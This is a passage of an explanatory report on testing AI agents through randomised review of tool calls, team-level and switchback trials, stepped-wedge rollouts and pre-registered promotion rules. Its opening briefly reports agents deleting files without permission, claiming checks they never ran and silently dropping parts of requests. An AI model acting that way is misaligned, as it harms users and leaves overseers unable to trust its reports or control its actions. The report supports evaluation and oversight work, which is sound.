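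User approval shows that the user was satisfied when they clicked. This is useful because users often understand the task better than any outside grader, but they can judge only what they notice. When a request had several parts, agents silently dropped one in 8% of cases. In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena found agents that had deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. Users who don't open the folder or repeat the check may well approve such work.

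The model can also affect who clicks. If users of a good model take their finished work and leave without clicking, while users of a bad one stay to complain, approval rates among those who click will understate the difference between the models. A click also comes too early to capture most later harm. This has mattered more since 27 October, when Arena began letting its agents act in users' email, calendars and other outside services. For the invented company, an engineer's approval would be a useful second outcome, but the company would still need to check whether the service stayed up the next day.

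### A coin flip before each tool call

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise within the run because drawing one configuration per session can't show which of an agent's steps needed attention. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, their software freezes the proposal, saves everything observed so far and flips a coin to decide whether the call runs directly or a reviewer checks it first. The design comes from mobile-health research, where it is called a micro-randomised trial.

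A review's effect depends on what happens later, so one experiment can answer several different questions. Imagine a shop whose agent handles each cancellation in three calls: it looks up the customer, reads the order and cancels it. In 20% of conversations, it starts with the wrong customer's record. A reviewer who checks any of the three calls notices and corrects the mistake. Without reviews, these conversations fail and the other 80% succeed.

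For a call with history *h*, meaning everything observed before the coin flip, Sawarni and colleagues define the effect of a review as

b(h; π) = E[ Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h ].

Y(1; π) is the conversation's final outcome if the reviewer checks this call, Y(0; π) is the outcome if the call runs directly, and π is the rule for reviewing later calls. They estimate three quantities:

- The effect of one review when later reviews stay random. If nobody checks the customer lookup, both later coin flips still miss the mistake a quarter of the time, so 5% of conversations fail. Reviewing the lookup prevents those failures and gains 5 points.
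- The effect of one review when none follow. Nobody else will catch the mistake, so reviewing the lookup gains the full 20 points.
- The gain from a whole review policy, such as checking every proposed cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing. This rule applies from the start of the conversation, and it also gains 20 points.

The two single-review effects are averages over conversations as they occur in the experiment, where coin flips may already have sent earlier calls to the reviewer:

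| Call | One review, later ones random | One review, none afterwards | Policy of reviewing only this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer | +5 | +20 | +20 |
| Read the order | +5 | +10 | +20 |
| Cancel the order | +5 | +5 | +20 |
| Sum | +15 | +35 | +60 |

Reviewing all three calls gains 20 points, which matches none of the sums. The reviews duplicate one another here, because a mistake only needs to be caught once. In other cases, reviews reinforce one another. If a conversation contains two separate mistakes, catching only one achieves nothing. A review can also change which calls the agent proposes next, so the agent may not face the same decisions under two different policies.

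The effect of reviewing cancellations, in the last row of calls, is small (+5) only because earlier reviews had already caught three-quarters of the mistakes. If a shop can check only one call per conversation, checking the cancellation works as well as checking either of the others. This row is the easiest to misread, because a shop that saw +5 might drop the review in favour of something that seemed better.

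### Estimating the three effects

The effect with random later reviews is the easiest to estimate, because the experiment ran exactly that way. The shop could simply compare the outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise by first training a model to predict the outcome from the history. With probability *e* of review, each call contributes

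D = m(h,1) − m(h,0) + (A/e) × [Y − m(h,1)] − [(1−A)/(1−e)] × [Y − m(h,0)],

where A is 1 for a reviewed call and 0 otherwise, and m(h,1) and m(h,0) are the predicted outcomes with and without review. Suppose the predictions are 70% and 60%, the reviewer checks the call, and the conversation succeeds. With *e* at one half, D is 0.10 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.70. If the conversation fails, D is 0.10 − 2 × 0.70 = −1.30.

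Single values like these mean little, but their average is the effect, even if the predictions are bad. If the true success rates are r₁ for reviewed calls of this kind and r₀ for unreviewed ones, the average of D is 0.10 + (r₁ − 0.70) − (r₀ − 0.60) = r₁ − r₀. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise. Calls in one conversation share an outcome, so Sawarni and colleagues treat the conversation, not the call, as the independent unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

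The other two effects concern reviewing patterns that the coin rarely produces. A conversation with ten calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having no reviews, so 2,280 such conversations would include about two with none. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume that a review's effect follows a simple formula based on recorded facts, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had failed. They fit the formula by working backwards from the end of the conversation, subtracting the estimated effects of later reviews before estimating those of earlier ones. This method is called g-estimation of a structural nested mean model.

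The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = E[ Y + Σ_t (π(H_t) − A_t) × b(H_t; π) ].

H_t is the history at call *t*, and π(H_t) is 1 if the policy would review that call. The sum adds the effect of each review that the policy requires but that was skipped because of the coin flip, and subtracts the effect of each review that was done because of the coin flip but that the policy wouldn't require. In the shop, 97.5% of conversations succeed under coin flips, because one mistake in eight gets no review at any of the three calls. To find the value of never reviewing, the analyst subtracts half of each effect in the "none afterwards" column, since each call was reviewed half the time. That gives 97.5 − (10 + 5 + 2.5) = 80%, the correct figure.

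### Results from simulated shops and phones

Sawarni and colleagues tried this on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop and must follow the shop's policies. They ran 228 tasks ten times with each of two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, for 2,280 randomised conversations per model. The reviewer was another model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer, but couldn't look anything up in the database.

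For GPT-5 nano, review raised the success rate of both calls that read data and calls that changed it. The confidence intervals lay above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect across all reading calls was close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped. Luna was a larger model thinking for longer, so these results may reflect the benefit of a better decision-maker more than that of review itself.

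The shop was simulated, so Sawarni and colleagues could check their modelling assumption by running nine review policies with GPT-5 nano, 456 times each. The direct and model-based estimates of the gain were both above zero for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the model-based 95% interval for eight. This is encouraging, but the test could miss fairly large errors in the model, because with success near 50%, the difference between two groups of 456 independent runs has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The model-based method did need fewer runs, since its 2,280 randomised conversations covered all nine policies at once, while testing them directly took 4,104.

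A second experiment used ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which the agent operates a simulated phone with up to 33 tools. GPT-5 nano completed 3,096 runs, each scored by how closely it met the task's requirements. Reviewing calls in the time and calculation category, with later reviews assigned at random, raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Someone who saw only the result for the whole category might have dropped a useful review.

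The timestamp result might also be due to chance. Sawarni and colleagues report effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls and don't adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. If reviews had no effect anywhere, two or three of the 49 intervals would still exclude zero on average. A simple correction for 33 tools would widen the timestamp interval to roughly −2 to 16. The unadjusted result has a p-value of about 0.02, which is above the threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using such estimates to choose candidates for a separate trial with its comparison fixed in advance, which seems right.

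The estimates for policies are less reliable than those for a single review followed by random later reviews, because the intervals for policies are valid only if the assumed formula is correct. In ToolSandbox, Sawarni and colleagues also chose the formula's structure after inspecting the data, and the intervals don't account for that choice. They acknowledge that stronger models may already have mastered both benchmarks, and that it is unknown whether review helps less as agents improve.

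### Flipping the coin on live incidents

The invented company could use the same design for its agent's restarts, but it would first have to decide which actions it is willing to randomise. An action should always go to a reviewer if a mistake would be serious and an engineer couldn't undo it in time. For this company, that would include deleting data, changing access rights, acting on several services at once and altering the alerts used to measure the outcome. The company could randomise restarts of the listed services, since it already lets the agent carry them out without approval.

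If the company always reviews an action, it can't learn from its own incidents how the review affects outcomes, just as it can't evaluate the agent on incidents it never sends to the agent. It could still compare two kinds of review, such as one engineer against two, or remove the review in a simulator. For an action of moderate risk, it could raise the chance of review to 90% and accept a less precise estimate of the review's effect.

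As with whole incidents, software should determine eligibility, here using the frozen proposal. Engineers may still stop a restart that was randomly assigned to proceed without review, but the company should then analyse it as unreviewed, for the same reason that it keeps overridden incidents in the agent's group.

Using human reviewers would also change the treatment. Luna was available for every call, and the time it took didn't count against the agent. If an engineer takes 12 minutes per decision, three reviews use more than half of the hour the company allows for an incident. An engineer who checks half of all calls may also check them less well than one who sees only a few, so the effect measured with coin flips might not hold if engineers reviewed fewer calls. The company could limit this by randomising only restarts and giving all other calls their usual treatment.

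A simulator can easily prevent spillovers between conversations by starting each one with a fresh copy of the shop. But the company's incidents can affect one another because they share services and engineers. For example, an engineer reviewing one restart is unavailable for the next.

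## Assigning whole teams or time periods

If the company flips a coin for each incident, both groups still depend on the same engineers, so the agent can change results in the comparison group, which is meant to show what would have happened without it. This effect is called a spillover, and random assignment doesn't remove it.

### When both groups need the same people

Suppose an average incident at the invented company takes 60 minutes when engineers handle every incident and 62 minutes when the agent does. The company, which doesn't know these figures, randomly assigns half of its incidents to the agent. Those take 57 minutes on average, while the engineers' incidents take 66. The agent appears to save 9 minutes per incident, but using it for every incident would add 2 minutes.

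The agent fixes easy incidents quickly and escalates difficult ones to the on-call engineer, who sets aside her own incident to answer. Her incident then takes longer, which makes the agent look better by comparison. Once the agent handles every incident, engineers have none of their own to set aside, so escalated incidents have to wait for one another. An intention-to-treat analysis counts escalated incidents in the agent's group, but this doesn't remove the bias, because the delayed incidents are in the other group.

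Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, give definitions that separate these effects. Write A(p) for the average time of the agent's incidents when it handles a share *p* of them, and B(p) for the average time of the engineers' incidents. The company wants the total effect, A(1) − B(0), but its test measures A(½) − B(½). The two are related by

A(1) − B(0) = [A(½) − B(½)] + [B(½) − B(0)] + [A(1) − A(½)].

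With the company's numbers, this is −9 + 6 + 5 = +2 minutes. The 6 is the spillover on the engineers' incidents, and the 5 is the extra time the agent's incidents take once all of them compete for the engineers' attention.

A small canary doesn't solve the problem. If both averages rise in proportion to the agent's share, the company would see these times:

| Agent's share | Agent's incidents | Engineers' incidents | Difference |
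|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 min | – |
| 5% | 52.5 min | 60.6 min | −8.1 |
| 50% | 57 min | 66 min | −9.0 |
| 100% | 62 min | – | – |

At 5%, the engineers' incidents are barely affected, but the agent's few escalations nearly always find a free engineer, so the apparent gain is about as large as at 50%. A company that tracked only the difference between the two averages would see it improve slightly as the rollout widened, even though both kinds of incident were taking longer. Plotting the averages separately would show the slowdown.

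Spang and colleagues describe a randomized test at Netflix that gave misleading results. During the Covid-19 pandemic, streaming services capped video quality to reduce the load on the internet, and congestion fell in some networks. But when Netflix randomly capped part of the traffic on a very congested network, the capped traffic had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the rest. The two kinds of traffic shared the same links, so the uncapped traffic could also use any capacity that capping freed. Spang and colleagues then ran different experiments on two similarly loaded links and compared the links with each other. This comparison showed that capping did reduce congestion, and that the original test had got the direction of some effects wrong.

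In their simpler laboratory experiment, ten applications shared one network link, and each used either one or two connections. Those with two got twice the throughput of those with one, but the extra throughput came entirely from the other applications. When all ten used two, their average throughput was the same as when all ten used one, and they had to resend more data.

Queues can produce the same error even when no one drops work. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (2022) analyses customers who need one of a limited number of resources and leave if all are occupied. For example, a repair desk has one technician who is busy half the time, and a new notice makes customers 10% more likely to ask for a repair if she is free. If a random half of customers see the notice, that half will get 10% more repairs than the other half, because both halves find her free equally often. If every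 customer sees the notice, she is busy more often and total repairs rise by only about 5%. The paper shows that the bias in such a test is about as large as the effect unless the resources are mostly idle.

Staffing levels are therefore part of what the company is testing. According to *Operational Dosage* (2024), trials of services with limited capacity usually don't report how they planned that capacity or what level of service people actually received. The company should record how long each escalation waited for an engineer, because otherwise it can't tell whether poor results came from the agent or from having too few engineers.

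Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If engineers read the agent's diagnoses in the shared incident channel and learn to look for the same signs, they also get better at handling incidents without the agent. The difference between the groups then understates how much the agent has helped the company.

### Giving the agent to whole teams

One remedy is to assign whole teams instead of individual incidents. Six of the company's 12 teams, chosen at random, give all their eligible incidents to the agent, and the other six carry on as before. Escalations from a team with the agent then interrupt only that team's engineers, unless teams share staff. If all 12 teams call on the same two database specialists, escalations from the teams with the agent still affect the other teams by taking up the specialists' time.

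The cost is precision. Incidents in the same team resemble one another because they involve the same services and the same people, so the hundredth incident from a team adds less information than the first. Compared with assigning incidents individually, assigning teams multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of incidents per team and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between teams.

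Suppose each team has 100 incidents a month, about 60% of incidents are successes, and ρ is 0.02. Even this small ρ gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The month's 1,200 incidents then give only about as much precision as 400 individually assigned incidents, and the margin of error on the difference in success rates grows from 5.5 percentage points to 9.6. Accounting for the small number of teams would make the margin slightly wider.

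Waiting for more incidents would barely reduce the margin, which would still be 8.0 points with 1,000 incidents per team and 7.8 with an unlimited number. The remaining uncertainty comes from which six teams happened to get the agent, and only adding teams can reduce it. The company should therefore assign the smallest unit that contains the spillover. If escalations go to whoever runs a particular service, it could assign services rather than teams and have 60 units instead of 12.

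The company can also compare each team's results with and without the agent. Some teams are always better than others, and comparing each team with itself removes that difference.

### Switching the agent on and off

In a switchback experiment, the company flips a coin before each time period to decide whether the agent handles all eligible incidents in that period or none. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes a ride-hailing firm that wants to test a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers got the new fares, they would change their behaviour, which could affect the drivers on the old fares. So the firm switches the whole city between the two versions, perhaps every hour or two for two weeks.

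Firms also use switchbacks when they have few units to compare. Bojinov and colleagues mention earlier work that used switchbacks to compare algorithms with humans at executing large financial trades.

The main difficulty is carryover, the effect of one period's assignment on later outcomes. When the company switches its agent off at noon, engineers may still be working through the morning's escalations. Suppose this backlog lasts an hour, so that incidents in the first hour after a switch take as long as they did in the previous period. If a fair coin assigns each two-hour period, the agent is equally likely to have been on or off in the period before, whatever the current assignment. Over many periods, the average difference between on and off is therefore zero in the first hour and the true 2 minutes in the second, so the company would measure an effect of only 1 minute.

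Longer periods reduce the bias. With eight-hour periods, the company would measure 1.75 minutes. It could also discard the data from the first hour after each switch, called a washout or burn-in period, and recover the full 2 minutes.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that when carryover fades gradually, a suitable washout makes the error shrink faster as the experiment gets longer. Over T periods, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, while with the washout it shrinks at a rate of √(log T / T). At those rates, a firm with two weeks of hourly data would need to run the standard design eight times as long to halve its error, but the washout design only about five times as long.

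Bojinov and colleagues define carryover of order *m* to mean that an outcome depends on the assignment in its own period and the *m* periods before it, but on nothing earlier. For example, they say that the effect of surge pricing typically fades after an hour or two. The quantity of interest is then the average difference

Y_t(1, 1, …, 1) − Y_t(0, 0, …, 0),

where the brackets list the assignments in the current period and the previous *m*. This comparison matches the company's question, because it contrasts having the agent continuously with not having it at all.

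Flipping the coin as often as possible is a mistake when there is carryover. If carryover lasts three hours, an hour is informative only when it and the three hours before it all had the same assignment. With a flip every hour, only one hour in eight is informative on average. With a flip every eight hours, 81% are, but two weeks contain only 42 flips, and precision also depends on the number of flips. Bojinov and colleagues derive the schedule that minimises the worst-case variance for a given carryover duration. They also propose a way to estimate that duration from a series of experiments, and report that a wrong guess increases variance only slightly.

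Nobody should know the next assignment in advance. An engineer who knows that the agent will be off tomorrow might postpone a risky release or bring it forward, and the periods would then differ in more than whether the agent was on. The company can avoid this by flipping the coin just before each period starts.

Switchbacks suit effects that disappear quickly, such as queueing. They are less suitable for the company's main outcome, which includes new incidents during the next day, because with hourly periods the company would often attribute problems left by the agent to the engineers. The company would need periods of about a week and would have to discard the first day or two of each. Twelve weeks would then give only 12 coin flips for the company as a whole. If spillovers stay within teams, each team can have a separate coin flip each week, which gives 144 flips over the same 12 weeks.

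No washout removes what engineers have learned from the agent.

### Introducing the agent in a random order

A company that expects lasting effects can switch each team once and never switch it back. In a stepped-wedge trial, every team starts without the agent and gets it at a randomly chosen time. For 12 teams in four steps, the schedule might look like this:

| Teams, in random order | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
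|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 11 | – | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| 2, 5, 12 | – | – | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| 1, 8, 9 | – | – | – | Agent | Agent |
| 3, 6, 10 | – | – | – | – | Agent |

Organisations already introduce new tools in stages, because they can train only a few teams at a time. A staggered trial changes only the order, which is decided by a random draw instead of the keenest managers going first. The trial is also easier to win support for because every team eventually gets the agent.

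The drawback is that the agent's share rises each month, while other things that affect outcomes may also change. Suppose the agent has no effect, but success rates rise by 3 points a month for other reasons, from 50% in month 1 to 62% in month 5. Averaged over all the team-months in the table, the success rate is 59% with the agent and 53% without it. The agent appears to add 6 points because most of its team-months are in the later months.

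*Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Nickless, Voysey and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes calendar time, which is the time since the study began, from exposure time, which is the time since a particular team got the treatment. In a stepped wedge, the two increase together, so an analysis that ignores calendar time attributes every general improvement to the agent. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) reports that a significant number of published trials had major shortcomings, including a failure to adjust for trends over calendar time.

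The usual adjustment is a model that Hussey and Hughes proposed. For incident *k* in team *i* and month *j*,

Y_ijk = μ + β_j + δX_ij + α_i + ε_ijk.

Here μ is the overall level, β_j is what month *j* adds for every team, and α_i is how much better or worse team *i* is than the average. X_ij is 1 if the team has the agent that month and 0 otherwise, ε_ijk is the variation between individual incidents, and δ is the effect of the agent. In the example with the rising success rates, the β terms would account for the rise of 3 points a month, and the estimate of δ would be close to zero.

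The α terms make the design much more precise than simply comparing teams. With 100 incidents per team each month and ρ still 0.02, five months of the stepped wedge give a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If six teams had the agent for all five months and six never did, comparing their success rates would give a margin of 8.2 points. The smaller margin depends on the model's assumptions that differences between teams stay the same from month to month, and that the agent has its full effect immediately and keeps it.

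### What parallel trends assume

Many companies have already introduced an agent to some teams before others without randomizing the order. They can still estimate its effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in teams that got the agent with the change in teams that didn't. Suppose the success rate of the first three teams rises from 52% in month 1 to 61% in month 2, when they get the agent. The other nine teams go from 54% to 58% without it. The estimated effect is (61 − 52) − (58 − 54) = 5 percentage points.

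This allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that the first three teams would also have improved by 4 points without the agent. This is the parallel trends assumption. In a stepped wedge, it holds on average because the order is random. Without randomisation, it could fail. For example, managers might give the agent first to a team that has just had a terrible month and would probably have recovered somewhat anyway, or to teams that were about to hire more people.

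In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) call the assumption "fundamentally untestable", because nobody observes how the treated group would have changed without treatment. A company can check whether the groups moved in parallel before anyone had the agent. If the first three teams were already improving faster in the previous six months, the 5 points are suspect. If they weren't, the assumption is more credible, but the trends might still have diverged in month 2.

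### How the standard regression fails when effects grow

When teams start using the agent on different dates, analysts usually fit one regression to all the data, with a term for each team, a term for each period and one term for the treatment. Economists call this two-way fixed effects. It has the same structure as the Hussey and Hughes model, except that it treats each team's level as a fixed quantity to estimate instead of a random draw. Both models can give badly wrong estimates if the agent's effect changes as a team gets used to it.

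Suppose an early team gets the agent in month 2 and a late team in month 3. The agent raises the early team's success rate by 1 point in its first month and by 3 points in its second. It also raises the late team's rate by 1 point in its first month. Without the agent, both teams would have stayed at 50%:

| Success rate | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 50% | 51% | 53% |
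| Late team | 50% | 50% | 51% |

Between months 1 and 2, the early team gains 1 point and the late team none, so the comparison gives the correct effect of +1. Between months 2 and 3, the late team starts using the agent and gains 1 point. The early team, which already has the agent, gains 2 points because the effect is growing. Using the early team as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 1 − 2 = −1, although every effect in the table is positive.

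The standard regression makes both comparisons and averages them. Its estimate from these six numbers is exactly zero, but the true average over the three team-months with the agent is +1.7.

More teams and a random order don't cure this. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, show that when the effect depends on exposure time, the Hussey and Hughes estimate is on average a weighted sum of the effects in each month of exposure. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. For the company's four-step schedule, with 100 incidents per team each month and ρ = 0.02, their formula gives:

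| Month with the agent | Weight | Slow growth | Late growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.94 | +1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | +2 | +1 |
| Third | −0.07 | +3 | +4 |
| Fourth | −0.17 | +4 | +7 |
| True average | | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Expected estimate | | +0.6 | −1.2 |

The estimate depends mostly on the first month with the agent, and improvements in the third and fourth months reduce it. In the last column, the agent never does harm and eventually adds 7 points, yet the company would probably conclude that it made things worse. This growth is quite plausible, because engineers need time to learn which of the agent's diagnoses to trust.

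### Repairing the estimate

Callaway and Sant'Anna's solution is to decide which comparisons are legitimate before averaging anything. They define a separate effect for each group of teams that started in period *g* and each later period *t*. If a team's effect can't begin before the agent arrives, and trends are parallel, this effect is

ATT(g, t) = [average change from period g − 1 to period t in teams that started using the agent in period g] − [average change over the same periods in teams without the agent].

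ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. The comparison teams are those that never get the agent or, if every team eventually gets it, those that don't have it yet. In the two-team example, the method would compare the two teams between months 1 and 2 but would not use the early team as a comparison after that. If a third team had never got the agent and had stayed at 50% throughout, the method would correctly estimate +3 for the early team in month 3 and +1 for the late team.

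Analysts can then average the effects in whichever way answers their question. Averaging by how long teams have had the agent shows whether it becomes more useful as they get used to it. Keeping the starting groups separate shows whether the teams that went first benefited more, which often happens when teams choose their own dates. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) reports that R and Stata, two common statistics programs, both have packages for the calculation.

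The method can't estimate the agent's effect in a month when every team has the agent, because no team is left for comparison. This happens in month 5 of the company's four-step schedule, so the method can estimate the effect for only six of the ten combinations of starting group and month with the agent. The company would learn nothing about the agent's effect on the last three teams or in any team's fourth month of use.

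Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also does not correct for violations of the parallel trends assumption. They applied it to increases in the minimum wage in American states between 2001 and 2007. They found no loss of teenage employment with a standard regression that allowed each region its own changes over time, but when they used their method to compare states with similar characteristics, they found that employment tended to fall. However, when they tested the trends before the increases, they still found evidence against the assumption, and they advise readers to interpret the results with care.

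Kenny and colleagues keep the regression but replace its single effect with one for each month of exposure, then average those. This method can use all five months of the company's schedule because it assumes that the effect depends only on how long a team has had the agent. Dropping the assumption of a constant effect would increase the company's margin of error from about 4.5 points to about 7. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* that such models can estimate either the average effect over a period of exposure or the effect at one point in time. The company should choose between these before it sees the data, because an agent that improves with use will have a larger effect in its fourth month than on average.

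The effect might also vary with calendar time. If the supplier improves the model in month 4, every team gets a better agent at once, however long it has had the old one. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) finds that an analysis based on the wrong measure of time, whether calendar time or time since a team got the agent, can produce an estimate with the opposite sign to the true average. The simple model with one constant effect is fairly robust when the effect varies with calendar time. Whether it is safer than the more flexible model therefore depends on whether people are getting used to the agent or the agent itself is changing.

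### Choosing when each team starts

The usual schedule, with no agent in the first month and the agent everywhere in the last, isn't the most informative. In both months, all teams are in the same condition, so there is no comparison within the month. Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, work out which starting times give the most precise estimate. If the agent has its full effect immediately, the best share of teams with the agent in period *t* of T is

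(2t − 1) / 2T.

Over five months, this gives 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Rounded to whole teams, the company would have the agent in 1, 4, 6, 8 and 11 of its 12 teams instead of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. This reduces the margin of error by only about 3%. The larger benefit is that one team still has no agent in month 5, so the company can estimate effects in that month without assuming that they follow the same course in every team. But a comparison with a single team would be very noisy, so the company might prefer to keep two or three teams without the agent.

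If the effect builds up over several periods, the best schedule starts a few teams at the beginning, most in the middle and a few at the end, so the number of teams using the agent follows an S-shaped curve. This also suits a cautious company, since only a few teams are exposed while the agent is new.

### The customer-support study

The best-known study of generative AI in a workplace, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), used a staggered, non-randomised rollout. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, at a large business-software company. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 read customer chats, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers decided what to send, so the assistant was a copilot rather than an AI agent.

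The software company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Two trainers gave all the training sessions, which limited how many workers could start each week, and the budget limited the total number. Managers chose who was trained and when. They sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disruption, so colleagues in one office got the assistant at different times. By the end, 1,636 workers had used it, and the data covered 3 million chats.

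The main outcome was the number of problems a worker resolved per hour. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 on average, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. But workers who later got the assistant were resolving 2.0 before they had it, so more than a third of the 0.8 gap already existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.47 per hour when they adjusted only for month and location. The estimate fell to 0.30, or 15.2%, when they also adjusted for experience and compared each worker with their own earlier record.

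This estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects regression, but the failure described above doesn't seem to have affected it much. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level, so early users were a reasonable comparison for later ones. More than two-thirds of the workers never got the assistant during the study, so users could also be compared with them throughout. Four newer estimators, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, gave similar results.

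Selection by managers is the greater worry. To reduce it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date on which the first person in a worker's team got the assistant to predict when that worker would get it. This removes bias from a manager's choice among team members, but not from whatever made some teams start before others. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 per hour, almost twice the main figure. We can therefore be fairly confident that the assistant helped, but less confident that the gain was 15%.

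About 50 workers took part in a small randomised trial in August 2020, before the rollout, and half of them got the assistant. The trial is inconclusive because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the workers in its comparison group. They instead compared the treated half with all other workers who didn't yet have the assistant and found similar effects, but this comparison is not randomised.

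Spillovers could have biased the result either way. The software company gave each chat to whoever was available, and workers with the assistant finished chats sooner and handled about 15% more per hour. If there weren't always customers waiting, some of those extra chats would otherwise have gone to colleagues without the assistant, so their hourly figures would have fallen and exaggerated the gain. Workers without the assistant may also have learned better replies from colleagues who had it, which would hide some of the gain.

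Workers seem to have learned from using the assistant. When it failed because of technical problems, those who had been using it still performed better than before they got it. If the software company had run a switchback, turning the assistant on and off by the hour, the "off" periods would have included this lasting benefit, and the estimated gain would have been too small.

Individual workers' results also differed widely from the average. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more problems per hour, while the best workers gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. Across all workers, the share of chats resolved rose from 82% by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, so nearly all of the gain came from speed.

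*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a newer experiment at Alibaba that tracked customers for longer after the chat ended. AI assistance shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings, but it didn't reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, so the faster service apparently didn't mean that more problems stayed solved.

The customer-support study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its rollout began in 2020. It estimated the effect of an assistant that used a 2020 model to suggest text, so a company can't use that estimate to predict the effect of a current agent that restarts services by itself.

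## Rules that decide when a rollout widens, stops or is reversed

In the customer-support study, the budget and the supply of trainers determined how fast the assistant spread. To base the pace on results instead, a company needs a promotion rule, the part of its gating policy that sets when the rollout widens, pauses or goes back a stage.

Suppose the invented company's agent handles a randomly chosen half of all eligible incidents, about 600 a month, and may restart listed services without asking. Engineers succeed in about 80% of such incidents. At the next stage, the agent could also roll back releases. Before collecting any outcomes at the current stage, the company writes down this rule:

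| What the rule fixes | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Incident resolved within an hour, with no new incident in the next day |
| Comparison | Incidents randomly assigned to the agent against those assigned to engineers |
| Margin | The agent may be at most 3 percentage points worse |
| Sample | Up to 2,880 incidents in each group |
| Looks at the outcome data | After 576, 1,152, 1,728, 2,304 and 2,880 incidents per group, or about once a month |
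| Harm limit | Pause at the seventh outage that the agent causes |
| Rollback trigger | Go back a stage if the agent acts outside its permissions, or if a look shows it to be more than 3 points worse |
| Permissions at the next stage | Restart or roll back listed services without asking, still for half of the incidents |
| Who may override | Any on-call engineer may stop the agent; the head of operations may delay a promotion but not bring it forward |

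If the results are still inconclusive at the last look, the agent stays at the current stage.

Writing the rule down, like choosing the primary outcome in advance, stops anyone from picking the most flattering comparison afterwards. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* shows that even a change of outcome prompted by outside events can distort a test. In one scenario, the false-positive rate was about 6% without a correction for the change and 2.5% with one.

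It also helps if the people who run the agent don't analyse the results. In the protocol for *REBOARREST, resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta*, a trial of a treatment for cardiac arrest, the statistician doesn't know which group is which, and a monitoring committee recommends whether to stop. The committee may also recommend stopping if a definite answer would take more than three times the planned number of patients. The company could add a similar rule, so that a comparison unlikely to give a definite answer doesn't run for years.

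Declaring a comparison in advance doesn't make it fair. In the first example, the agent that got the easy incidents would still have passed a promotion rule written a year earlier, and more data would only have narrowed the interval around its misleading 25-point lead.

### Why "no significant harm" isn't enough

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that teams running canary tests of ordinary software commonly release a change to everybody if they observe no significant effect. This is a weak standard for an agent, because a bad agent is more likely to pass when the company measures fewer incidents. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 75% and the engineers' is 80%. With 200 incidents in each group, a test at the usual 5% level would fail to find significant harm about 78% of the time. With 50 in each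 group, it would fail about 91% of the time.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the agent. The company chooses a margin, which is the largest loss it would accept, and promotes the agent only if the whole confidence interval lies above that loss. With a single look and a margin of 3 points, the condition is

estimated effect − 1.96 × standard error > −3 points.

These three results show how the two standards differ:

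| Incidents per group | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) | Significant harm? | Passes the 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5.0 (−13.2 to +3.2) | No | No |
| 2,800 | −0.5 (−2.6 to +1.6) | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | −1.5 (−2.3 to −0.7) | Yes | Yes |

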